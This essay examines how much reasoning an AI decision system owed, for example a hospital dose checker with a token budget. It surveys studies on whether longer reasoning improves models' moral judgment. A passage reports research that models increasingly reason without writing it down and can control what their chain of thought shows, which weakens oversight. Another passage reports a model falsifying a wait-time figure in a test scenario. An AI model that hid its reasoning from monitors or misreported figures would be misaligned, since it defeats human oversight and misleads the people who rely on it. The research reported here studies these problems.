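The rules of tic-tac-toe and chess determine which strategies never lose. Many adults know such a strategy for tic-tac-toe, but nobody had one for chess when Artemov and Kuznets compared the two games in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014). They complain that most logics of limited reasoners can't explain this difference. These logics list the facts a reasoner knows or has thought about. The list can leave out the chess strategy, but it doesn't explain why that strategy is harder to find.

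Artemov and Kuznets measure difficulty by how fast it grows with the size of the problem. They ask how long a proof of F must be relative to the statement that someone knows F. A logic passes their weak test if, whenever it contains a valid statement that F is known, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that statement (growing like its square or cube, for example, rather than doubling with every added symbol). It passes the strong test if there is also a fast, mechanical way to construct the proof from the statement. As examples, they note that stating Fermat's last theorem never helped anyone know it was true, whereas the proof of the four color theorem that the program Coq produced contains enough detail for another computer to check it.

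Standard logics of knowledge fail both tests. They express "F is known" by putting a single symbol in front of F, so the statement is only one symbol longer than F. They could pass the weak test only if every logical truth had a proof not much longer than the truth itself. Artemov and Kuznets show that this would make NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, equal to co-NP, the class in which every "no" has one. The logics could pass the strong test only if finding such proofs were about as easy as checking them (P = NP). Complexity theorists generally assume that neither NP = co-NP nor P = NP is true.

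These results are about whole logics and about growth, so a judge can't use them to settle whether 500 tokens were enough for one file, but she can borrow the distinction between the tests. If she thinks a conclusion was within reach, she should at least be able to point to a route that fit within the system's budget. That meets only the equivalent of the weak test, so she also has to explain how the system would have found the route. The dosing file contains a route of six easy steps, and a system with 500 tokens still misses it nine times in ten.

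How fast the required compute grows with the size of a problem also explains why the same increase in budget helps a lot on one problem and hardly at all on another. Suppose a patient takes 20 drugs and the system has just enough compute to check them for danger. How many drugs it could check with twice the budget depends on how much work each additional drug adds.

| What the system has to check | Checks for 20 drugs | Drugs it can handle with twice the budget |
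|---|---|---|
| Each drug alone | 20 | 40 |
| Every pair of drugs | 190 | 28 |
| Every combination of drugs | About 1 million | 21 |

When a system has to check every combination of drugs, a thousand times the compute raises the number of drugs it can handle only from 20 to 30. A better method can sometimes avoid the exhaustive search, so the system can handle many more drugs on the same budget.

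Checking an answer is often far cheaper than finding it. It is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product, although, as Artemov and Kuznets point out, the product contains all the information needed. Where a cheap check exists, a system can extend its reach by guessing repeatedly. If one attempt of 500 tokens finds the hidden danger with probability 0.1 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts finds it is

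1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90,

for a total of 11,000 tokens. When an attempt reports a danger, the system can confirm it by repeating the calculation with the three entries. In reality, attempts by the same model tend to share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. There is also no comparably short way to confirm that a file is safe, since the system would have to rule out a danger anywhere in it.

### How reliable is reliable enough

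Given the same file and the same budget, a language model can find the danger on one run and miss it on the next. So reach is a matter of probability, and the judge needs to know what the probability refers to. A success rate of 0.6 over many files could mean that the system has a 60 percent chance with each file, or that it always finds the danger in 60 percent of the files and never in the rest. In the second case, the average is misleading, because the system will either always or never find the danger in the file at issue.

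The remedy is to run the system repeatedly on the file in question. If a judge runs it 20 times and requires at least 16 successes, a system with a true success rate of 0.9 on that file will pass about 96 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 0.6 will pass only about 5 percent of the time.

That still leaves the choice of threshold. One way to defend a figure is to ask what a miss tells us about the system. Say that the system misuses its budget in one run out of ten, perhaps by stopping early or pursuing something irrelevant, and that it always misses the danger when it does. When it uses the budget well, it finds the danger with probability p. The chance that a given miss resulted from misuse is then

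0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − p)).

The share of misses that involve misuse is 11 percent at p = 0.1, 22 percent at p = 0.6, 53 percent at p = 0.9, and 92 percent at p = 0.99. If we counted everything above one half as within reach, we would say the system with 5,000 tokens (p = 0.6) ought to find the danger, although 78 percent of its misses would involve no misuse. Misuse is the more likely explanation for a miss only when p exceeds about 0.89.

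On these figures, a threshold of about 0.9 is reasonable. At that threshold, the danger is just within reach with 20,000 tokens and out of reach with 5,000, so under the feasible standard the 5,000-token system had no obligation to find it. If misuse were rarer, most misses would be bad luck even at 0.9, and the threshold would have to be higher.

The success rate at which a task counts as within a system's reach shouldn't drop when lives are at stake. High stakes are a good reason to use more reasoning compute or to refuse to answer, but they don't make a system able to do what it manages one time in ten. An engineer writing a specification can set a pass mark to suit the stakes, because a pass mark isn't a claim about ability. A hospital can require its dose checker to find 99 percent of hidden dangers, even if that rules out every available system.

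### Who is affected and how far ahead to look

So far, the conclusion has followed from the evidence. Many moral decisions depend on effects that spread from person to person over time, and there a limited reasoner has to choose what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality* (2026), model this choice with two quantities. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups that the reasoner represents separately plus the number of links between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that it follows the consequences. The cost is

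Cost(b, H) = αb + βbHᵖ,

where α and β are positive constants and p, which here is an exponent and not a probability, is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of following it forward. With a fixed budget, a reasoner that considers more people can't look as far ahead. The formula omits the cost of comparing alternative plans, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the horizon.

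Kanwal and colleagues measure the damage by regret, which is the true long-run value of the best available action minus that of the action the limited reasoner chooses.

In their example, a moderator oversees a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector, who is the only link between the two groups. The extremists start with a polarization score of 1, the connector with 0.6 and the moderates with 0. Polarization spreads along the links. A sanction immediately cuts a person's score to 0.2 and their influence on others to a tenth, but it causes resentment. The resentment raises their score at every later step and fades by only 5 percent per step. Welfare falls as polarization rises and as linked people disagree more. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The table gives the total value of three possible decisions, and the value closest to zero is the best.

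| Horizon | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

With a horizon of 2, the moderator sanctions all three. This cuts off the moderates from the extremists, which helps immediately. But the connector is linked to everyone, so their resentment spreads through the whole network over the following steps. With a horizon of 10, the moderator foresees enough of this spread to sanction only the extremists, which is also the best decision in the long run. The regret of the short-sighted decision is −0.634 − (−0.955), or about 0.32.

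The network has five people and six links, so b = 11. If we set α and β to 1 and the exponent to 2 for illustration, the decision with a horizon of 2 takes 11 + 11 × 4 = 55 units of compute. The better decision, with a horizon of 10, takes 11 + 11 × 100 = 1,111 units, about twenty times as much.

Looking further ahead doesn't help a moderator that has grouped people badly. If it puts the extremists and the connector in one group, it has to treat all three alike, so it can't sanction just the extremists. Its regret is then 0.32 at any horizon. Grouping people into extremists, connector and moderates also simplifies the full network, but the moderator loses nothing by it because the extremists and the connector stay separate.

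A rule can sometimes replace the extra compute. Kanwal and colleagues represent deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties, as a ban on certain actions, and note that this shortens the search. Suppose the connector has done nothing wrong and the moderator may not punish the innocent. The moderator then can't sanction all three, so even with a horizon of 2 it sanctions only the extremists. A system can therefore use what it learned in training to reach a good decision on a budget too small to work out the consequences.

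### Facts, forecasts and moral principles

Kanwal and colleagues assume a fixed moral objective. They stipulate how welfare depends on polarization, and their reasoner knows both this and exactly how polarization spreads. By "moral progress" they mean lower regret relative to that objective, and they say they are not arguing for any particular values. More steps bring the moderator closer to the right decision because they have already defined what is right. If each step counted 0.1 times as much as the one before instead of 0.9, sanctioning all three would be best at every horizon. The moderator could not learn which of these two numbers to use by looking further ahead.

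Kanwal and colleagues go on to describe ethical theories as strategies for using a limited compute budget. In their account, utilitarians consider many people and add up their welfare, contractualists look closely at the strongest objections of a few, and virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions without calculating. They admit that these are caricatures. A more serious problem is that many contractualists think the utilitarian's sum is the wrong thing to maximize, so they do not see themselves as approximating it with less compute. A reasoner with unlimited compute would still have to decide whether they were right.

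Whether more compute helps a system reach an answer depends on the kind of answer. It helps most clearly when the answer follows from known facts, as the danger follows from the contents of the dosing file. A system with more tokens is more likely to find that danger.

Forecasts are different because they depend on evidence as well as compute. A real moderator would have to estimate from data how fast resentment fades. Once it has learned all it can from the data, further reasoning adds nothing, and the best-supported forecast may still be a probability of 0.6. Uncertainty also grows as the forecast extends further ahead. If each of ten steps has an independent 90 percent chance of going as predicted, the whole sequence has only a 35 percent chance. Compute therefore brings a well-supported probability within reach, rather than certainty. A system that reaches such a probability and acts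 sensibly on it has done what it ought, in the evidence-relative sense, even if events turn out differently than it expected.

Some work on moral principles is ordinary inference. A moderator might hold that it should minimize polarization and that it should never punish the innocent, and not notice that these principles can conflict until it considers the connector. Finding such conflicts takes reasoning, so more compute helps. It is much less clear that compute can settle which principle should give way. The philosopher John Rawls recommended revising principles and judgments about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together. But two people who start from different judgments may arrive at different, internally consistent sets of principles.

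If moral principles are like theorems, true whether or not anyone has proved them, longer reasoning may bring them within reach, and a system with a large compute budget might be at fault for missing one. If they depend instead on what people would endorse after reflection, a system also needs facts about those people, and it can't learn all of them by reasoning. If there are no moral truths, longer reasoning can make a system's principles more consistent but not more correct. Philosophers have not settled which of these views is right.

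Nobody can measure how often a system works out the right moral principles, as one can measure how often it spots hidden dangers, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. A tester can check whether a system gives the same verdict from run to run and however the question is worded, but a system that does so may still be wrong. It seems fair to expect a system with more compute to notice more of the implications of the principles it accepts, and more of the conflicts between them. The claim that it could have worked out an entirely new principle needs support other than success rates.

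### Errors in judging what was within reach

A reviewer who knows that a patient came to harm will turn straight to the three relevant entries in the file, and the danger will look obvious. The system would have had to find those entries without being told about the harm. To correct for hindsight, she can mix the file with others, most of which contain no hidden danger, and test the system on all of them using the nurse's original request. If every test file came from an incident report, the system could detect this and infer that there was a danger to find.

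The wording of a request can also reveal the answer. Bjerring and Skipper test a reasoner's competence by putting the conclusion to it as a question, and they point out that the question itself prompts the inference. Someone who asks whether a dose is safe for a patient with weak kidneys has already done most of the search. The nurse in the hospital case only asked the system to confirm a dose, which didn't direct it to the kidneys.

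Poor prompting leads to the opposite error, underestimating what a system can find. A model that fails when a tester demands a one-word answer might succeed if asked to list every value that affects the maximum dose. The fault can also lie in the software around the model, as when the selection step that Yang and colleagues examined threw away correct programs. Before concluding that a system could not find something, a judge should try several reasonable instructions and go by the best result. An instruction is fair if someone could have written it before seeing this particular file, which rules out one that mentions this patient's kidneys.

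Models can also do some of their reasoning internally, without writing it down, and they are getting better at it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this ability with mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such results as a problem for oversight, because people often rely on written reasoning to see what a model is doing. For someone trying to establish what was within a model's reach, the results mean that a short transcript is weak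 evidence that the model did little thinking.

Part of the explanation is how developers build and train models. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately after initial training. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. The study also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. So a model may have considered kidneys even if its transcript never mentions them.

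Token counts are also a poor measure of computation because some models do more computation per token than others. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. Such a model can do several times as much computation per token as one that goes through its layers once. Two models with the same cap of 500 tokens may therefore be able to work out very different things from the same file. To find out what each could have noticed, a judge has to run both on that file under that cap.

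## Checking whether longer reasoning improves moral judgement in current models

In the dosing case, we stipulated that more tokens make the system more likely to find a hidden danger. A larger budget gives us a reason to expect more of a real system only if using the budget makes that system more likely to be right. We need experiments to find out whether this holds for moral judgment.

The dosing file has a right answer, but people disagree about the answers to many moral questions, so researchers often use measures other than correctness, such as agreement (whether different models reach the same verdict), consistency (whether one model keeps its verdict when something irrelevant changes) or fit with human judgment (whether a model's verdicts match those of human participants). All three can be high when the answer is wrong. Five dose checkers that ignore kidney function will all confirm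 the same dangerous dose. They will do so however the nurse words her request, and their answers will match those of any pharmacist who also overlooks the kidneys.

### Turning reasoning on

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, both with reasoning off and with it on at a fairly light setting. Some were trolley problems, in which saving five people from a runaway trolley means that one other person dies. Others concerned current controversies such as autonomous weapons. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

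| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Cited ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed 1 to 9 percent of verdicts, and it changed the ethical theory a model cited more often. Madur did not label any verdict as correct, so Qwen's nine changes could be corrections, new mistakes or a mixture.

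The models also did very different amounts of reasoning. Qwen used 80 times as many tokens as Claude, which averaged only a sentence or two, so we can infer almost nothing from Claude's steady verdicts about how it would judge with thousands of tokens. Gemini's lowest setting still allows a little reasoning, so Madur compared minimal reasoning with low reasoning for that model.

Across all 100 scenarios, reasoning barely affected agreement between the models. It was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Madur then looked at the 21 scenarios on which the models had not all agreed with reasoning off. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree in a four-to-one split and four agree in a three-to-two split. With reasoning on, the average number of agreeing pairs in these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement rose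 on ten of the scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

Madur treats this result as suggestive only. Its p-value is 0.026, but it was one of about 20 comparisons and is not significant after correcting for them. Agreement on the disputed scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so there may have been no real change.

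Madur's choice of scenarios may also exaggerate the gain. These 21 are the ones the models happened to disagree on when reasoning was off, and some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared if the models had answered again, still without reasoning. Similarly, of the 79 scenarios on which all five models had agreed, four no longer had unanimous answers when reasoning was on. A cleaner test would pick the disputed scenarios from one set of runs and measure the change against a fresh set.

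Even a solid rise in agreement would not show that the models' answers are correct, because models trained on similar texts can share a mistake. Madur notes that all five models were almost certainly trained on the classic scenarios, so their unanimous answers to those scenarios may partly reflect memorization.

### Consistency when irrelevant details change

Madur's scenarios included ten sets of three that differed only in a detail about a person, such as race, age or religion. DeepSeek's verdicts varied within three sets with reasoning off and within one with it on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two sets to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. No model became less consistent with reasoning on, but these are small numbers.

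Larger tests of consistency are less encouraging. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first tested four models without extended reasoning. Trivial edits to a post changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about the same share as when a model answered the unedited post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 percent, although this added no information about the conflict.

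Reasoning models' moral verdicts can still depend on how a question is asked. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the question format for four reasoning models on a sample of 1,200 posts, 19.4 percent of verdicts changed. That is slightly below the 22 to 28 percent they found for the other models, but reasoning may not explain the difference, since these were different models.

They also searched 9,831 reasoning traces for signs that a model had checked its conclusion or considered an alternative. When the models did this on a post in all three formats, the verdicts agreed across formats 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when they never did. When one model checked itself on a post, the others did so 85.2 percent of the time, which suggests that difficult posts cause both the checking and the instability. The lower agreement therefore doesn't show that checking makes verdicts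 unstable, and frequent checking in a trace is better evidence that the post was hard than that the answer was careful.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied the amount of reasoning instead of just switching it on. The cases were 30 management decisions, not moral dilemmas, but they also called for judgment. Each had two versions that differed only in something that should not affect the answer. To test for anchoring, for example, one version mentioned an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate. Kraishan scored the bias as

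s = k(μ₁ − μ₀) / (n − 1),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average answers with and without the irrelevant feature and n is the number of options on the answer scale. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model erred in the direction people usually do. If an arbitrary number moves the average answer on an 11-point scale from 5 to 6.6, the score is 0.16, which was about the average effect of anchoring in the study.

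Kraishan set reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and made 12,350 calls to seven models. No model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned more. But the limits only weakly controlled how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens under the 1,024 limit and only 620 under the 8,192 limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under every limit above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79 percent of calls. The results therefore cover only the reasoning the models actually did, which averaged at most about 3,400 tokens on any case.

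Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five cases that tested for it, but only by about a tenth. With so few cases, the reduction was not statistically significant, though it was larger than any produced by increasing reasoning.

Consistency can also improve while judgement stays the same or gets worse. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it chose. Reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict on 14.3 percent of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 percent afterwards.

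The model's judgment did not improve to match. In a test that presented conflicts from both people's perspectives, it sided with whoever was telling the story 45.3 percent of the time before training and 44.0 percent after. Its rate of accepting a user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent. Its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, on the test that came closest in the study to asking moral questions with an answer key.

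The training seems to have rewarded a decisive style, since the model's answers contained many more words such as "must" and "should". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will rely on the easiest premise available, often the one the user supplied.

Their experiment changed the model's training rather than its reasoning budget, and the trained model's thinking became shorter. In a second version, the training also shaped the model's thinking. That model thought for longer on advice posts than the first trained model (462 words against 343) and accepted the user's framing 5.8 percentage points more often. So when researchers report that longer reasoning made a model more consistent, we still need to check whether its answers were better.

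### Whether models act on their own judgment

A model can also be inconsistent by doing what it has judged to be wrong. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested small open models for this on 248 scenarios where breaking a norm brings some advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. As an observer, OLMo-3-7B judged that Dana should report the true figure, but in her position it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. On the scenarios selected for this comparison, it acted against its own judgement about one time in five.

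Reblitz-Richardson then gave the models up to 512 tokens before they acted, either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation without evaluating it. OLMo was 7.7 percentage points less likely to choose the norm-breaking option after moral reasoning than after restating, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was 35 points less likely. Both conditions allowed the same number of tokens, so the content of the reasoning seems to have made the difference. Adding only a sentence that named the norm at stake produced about a third of the effect on OLMo.

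The effect of length was less clear. Just 64 tokens of moral reasoning lowered Llama's norm-breaking by 20.5 points but had no detectable effect on OLMo. OLMo finished its reasoning within 512 tokens in only 8 percent of runs, so Reblitz-Richardson let it continue to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios. Its decision stayed the same on 12 and changed on the other four, but not always in the same direction. Sixteen scenarios are too few to show whether the extra length helped.

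In most of these scenarios, the option that follows the norm also does less harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT write a separate set, and kept 264 scenarios. In each, obeying a written approval rule harms an absent third party, while openly breaking it prevents the harm and gains the agent nothing. Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to protect the third party in these scenarios. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the harm in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning, but in only 65 with it. Of its 44 direct switches between breaking and following the rule, 42 were to following it. Llama mostly switched to contacting the approver, which respects the rule but comes too late to prevent the harm.

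It is debatable whether the change was a mistake. The author, the only human to review any of these scenarios, checked ten and would have broken the rule in nine. Someone else might think that an AI system should respect approval rules even in those cases. When GPT-OSS judged the scenarios separately after reasoning, it sided with the action it had chosen after reasoning in 25 of the 31 cases that could show whether its judgments and actions agreed. They could agree even if both gave the rule too much weight.

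Other studies differ on whether deliberation brings a model's actions into line with its values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that four models stated with their actions in 500 scenarios, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Deliberate reasoning lowered the score for three models, including GPT-4o, which fell from 0.453 to 0.415. Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly, from 0.477 to 0.498. Reblitz-Richardson instead compared each action with the model's verdict on that same scenario. The two measures can give different results, because a model may have to act against one value it professes in order to respect another.

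Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Think Before You Lie*. When honesty had a downside, reasoning consistently made models more honest, across sizes and several model families, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. But the models' written reasoning often predicted their final behavior poorly. Yuan and colleagues think that producing more tokens helps partly by moving a model toward its more stable defaults, which were honest in their tests. If they are right, longer reasoning may improve a model's behavior without giving it better reasons, and the benefit depends on its defaults being good.

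### Fit with human judgment

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models on health care decisions, running seven of the models both with and without reasoning. In the main scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness.

Reasoning brought the models closer to people on one question, how responsible Patient B was. Without reasoning, the models generally held B less responsible than people did, both for the disease and for missing out on the transplant. Reasoning raised the ratings of five of the seven models, two of them by more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

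Reasoning clearly did not move the models toward the human choice about who should get the kidney. About 68 percent of human participants gave it to Patient A, while most models chose at random between the patients. Models with reasoning gave it to A 9.4 percent of the time, compared with 24.7 percent for models without reasoning. The two groups did not contain exactly the same models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. In most of the traces where a model judged B highly responsible but still chose at random, it acknowledged the responsibility and set it aside for the sake of fairness.

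Reasoning brought the models' ratings closer to human judgment, but not their decision. Neither result establishes who should get the kidney. Some philosophers think patients' past choices should affect their claim on scarce care, while others think everyone in equal need should have an equal chance. Hosseini and colleagues do not take a side. If the second view is correct, the models were right to depart from the majority. The human participants also came mainly from Western, educated populations, so a different sample might have set a different benchmark.

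### Better reasoning and correct answers

Another approach is to grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or explain a trade-off, and each has a weight from −3 to 3. To check that the criteria did not favor one side, the researchers scored expert answers that argued well for opposite conclusions, and the scores were almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). The score therefore measures how well a model reasons, not whether its verdict is correct.

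The smallest model scored highest in the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, and the middle one scored highest in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. *MOREBENCH* suggests that small models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria, while large models do more of it internally. Scores barely correlated with results on mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Models were fairly good at avoiding harmful advice, but met only 27 to 65 percent of the criteria for weighing considerations against each other.

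To correct for length, *MOREBENCH* multiplied each model's average score by 1,000 and divided it by the average number of characters in its reasoning. The largest model then scored highest in four of the five families. But the correction is so severe that a model scoring 50 with 4,000 characters ends up with 12.5 and beats one scoring 60 with 6,000, which gets 10 even though its reasoning covered more of what the experts wanted. The correction thus replaces a score that favors long reasoning with one that favors short reasoning. Neither score shows whether a given model reasons better with a larger reasoning budget, because *MOREBENCH* compared different models and did not vary any one model's budget.

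How a model organizes its reasoning may matter more than how long it reasons. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models 100 scenarios from labelled datasets. The models matched the labels 53.8 percent of the time when they answered freely, and 60.8 percent when they worked through four steps (the issue, the context, different perspectives and a final judgment). Requiring them to use a single ethical theory in those steps removed the gain (53.4 percent). At least some of the labels record what ordinary people thought, so these scores partly measure agreement with human judgment.

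Evidence about correctness alone has to come from non-moral questions. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks with definite answers on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, a prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. In its reasoning traces, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent, while OpenAI's o3 improved as its reasoning budget grew.

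Gema and colleagues also ranked five answers to the same question by length. On prompts with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers were correct about 70 percent of the time and its longest about 30 percent. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. On logic puzzles, several models did better when the researchers asked for more reasoning, but when the length was left to the models, most did worse on their longer attempts. Testers therefore have to set the reasoning budget themselves to learn what a larger one does.

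These failures are not the norm. The same study found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the conditions that caused the failures are common in practice. A dosing file is long and full of numbers unrelated to the dose, so a system with more tokens has more opportunity both to find the three relevant entries and to fix on irrelevant ones.

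### Testing whether a given model's budget matters

Together, these experiments don't support a general presumption that a larger reasoning budget improves a model's moral judgement. It is more reasonable to expect improvement when the answer follows from known facts than when the model has to weigh values against each other. Most of the models tested are at least a generation old, so finding out whether longer reasoning helps a particular current model requires testing that model.

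She needs cases that resemble the disputed one and have answers that experts settled beforehand. Suppose the disputed system approved a treatment without noticing that the patient had refused it. She could collect 50 files with a valid refusal somewhere in the notes and pair each with a near-identical file that has none. The pairs prevent a system from passing by rejecting every treatment. Some files should contain a lot of irrelevant detail. In some, following the hospital's usual procedure should lead to the wrong answer, because the models that Reblitz-Richardson tested adhered more to rules as they reasoned.

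The judge then runs the same model on all 100 files at the smaller and the larger budget, several times each, without tools that could bring in new information. She records how many tokens the model uses, because Kraishan's results show that a higher limit may hardly change the amount of reasoning. She also has the model spend a similar number of tokens restating each file before it answers. If restating helps just as much, the gain comes from rereading the file or writing more, not from moral reasoning.

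Whether the larger budget improves accuracy depends on the direction of the changes. If the model's majority answer differs between the two budgets on 30 files, with 22 going from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, accuracy has risen by 14 percentage points. Luck alone would produce a split at least that favorable less than 1 percent of the time. If the changes divide 15 to 15, accuracy has not improved. With only nine changed verdicts, as for Qwen in Madur's study, at least eight would have to be corrections before luck became an unlikely explanation, since the probability of getting that many by luck is about 2 percent.

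If accuracy rises, the judge can expect more of the model at the larger budget on similar cases, provided the model succeeds often enough for the answer to count as within its reach. If the model used many more tokens and accuracy stayed flat, the larger budget gives her no reason to expect more. If the model used few of the extra tokens, she has learned how it behaves at that setting but not what longer reasoning would achieve.

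An evaluator can't run this test on a question that still divides informed people, such as who should get a donated kidney. She can check whether a larger reasoning budget leads the model to identify more of the relevant considerations, and fault it for missing one that it reliably identifies at that budget. But she can't require a particular verdict just because the model had more tokens.

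## Deciding how much thinking was owed

A dosing system that could find a hidden danger with 20,000 tokens does not automatically have a duty to use them. You have no duty to multiply your phone number by your neighbor's, because nothing depends on the answer. When people do have a duty to think or inquire, it is usually because doing so helps them fulfil another duty. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of checking that nobody is standing behind your car before you reverse. That duty comes from the duty not to injure people, and a look over the shoulder usually satisfies it. Inspecting the road for ten minutes would prevent hardly any more injuries. The amount of thinking a system owed likewise depends on how much its decision would probably have improved with more thinking, and on the time and resources the extra thinking would have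 taken.

### The value of computation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a kind of rationality, "type II", that counts the cost of thinking. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later applied the idea to individual pieces of reasoning. Suppose a system would take action a if it stopped now, and action a* if it first carried out some further computation, c. The value of that computation is

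V(c) = E[U(a*)] − E[U(a)] − cost(c),

where U measures how good the outcome is, E stands for the expected value, and the cost covers money, delay and other uses of the hardware. The stopping rule is to keep reasoning as long as some further computation has a positive value, and to act when none does. If the computation can't change the action, the first two terms cancel and only the cost remains. A system that will confirm the dose whatever it finds gains nothing by thinking about it.

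To apply the rule correctly, a system has to value the whole course of reasoning, from finding the entries in the dosing file to reading off the lower dose. Finding the patient's age alone doesn't change the decision, and neither does finding the weight alone, so a system that considered only whether the next hundred tokens were worth generating might stop at once.

Further reasoning by a real model can also have negative value, even when tokens cost nothing, since Gema and colleagues found tasks on which it lowered accuracy. Good showed in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of an ideal reasoner's decision, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a real model's reasoning.

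### How long to think about a dosing file

Suppose that the system can't consult anyone and that withholding the drug would be worse for patients than a 2 percent risk of harm. If the system finds a danger, the nurse gives the lower dose and the harm doesn't happen. Reasoning that finds a hidden danger with probability p therefore avoids an average of 0.02 × 100 × p = 2p units of harm per file. If every 1,000 tokens cost 0.02 units, using t thousand tokens has a net gain of

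2p − 0.02t

compared with confirming the dose without reasoning. The table also gives the results for a price a hundred times lower and for an urgent patient, whose worsening condition makes delay ten times as costly. The best result in each column is in bold.

| Tokens | Harm avoided | Net gain at 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | Net gain at 0.0002 | Net gain at 0.2 (urgent patient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
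| 500 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.1999 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.199 | **0.20** |
| 20,000 | 1.80 | **1.40** | 1.796 | −2.20 |
| 100,000 | 1.82 | −0.18 | **1.80** | −18.18 |

At the standard price, when the cap rises from 500 to 20,000 tokens, the system ought to think for longer and, because it can then find the danger, ought to find it. Raising the cap again to 100,000 lets the system find more dangers but doesn't oblige it to, because over 10,000 files the extra reasoning would catch two more dangers and avoid 200 units of harm at a cost of 16,000.

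With the urgent patient, the system should stop at 5,000 tokens even if its cap is 20,000. Suppose it stops there and misses a danger it could have found with the remaining tokens. It was still not obliged to find that danger, because the expected harm from the delay was greater than the expected harm that more reasoning would have prevented.

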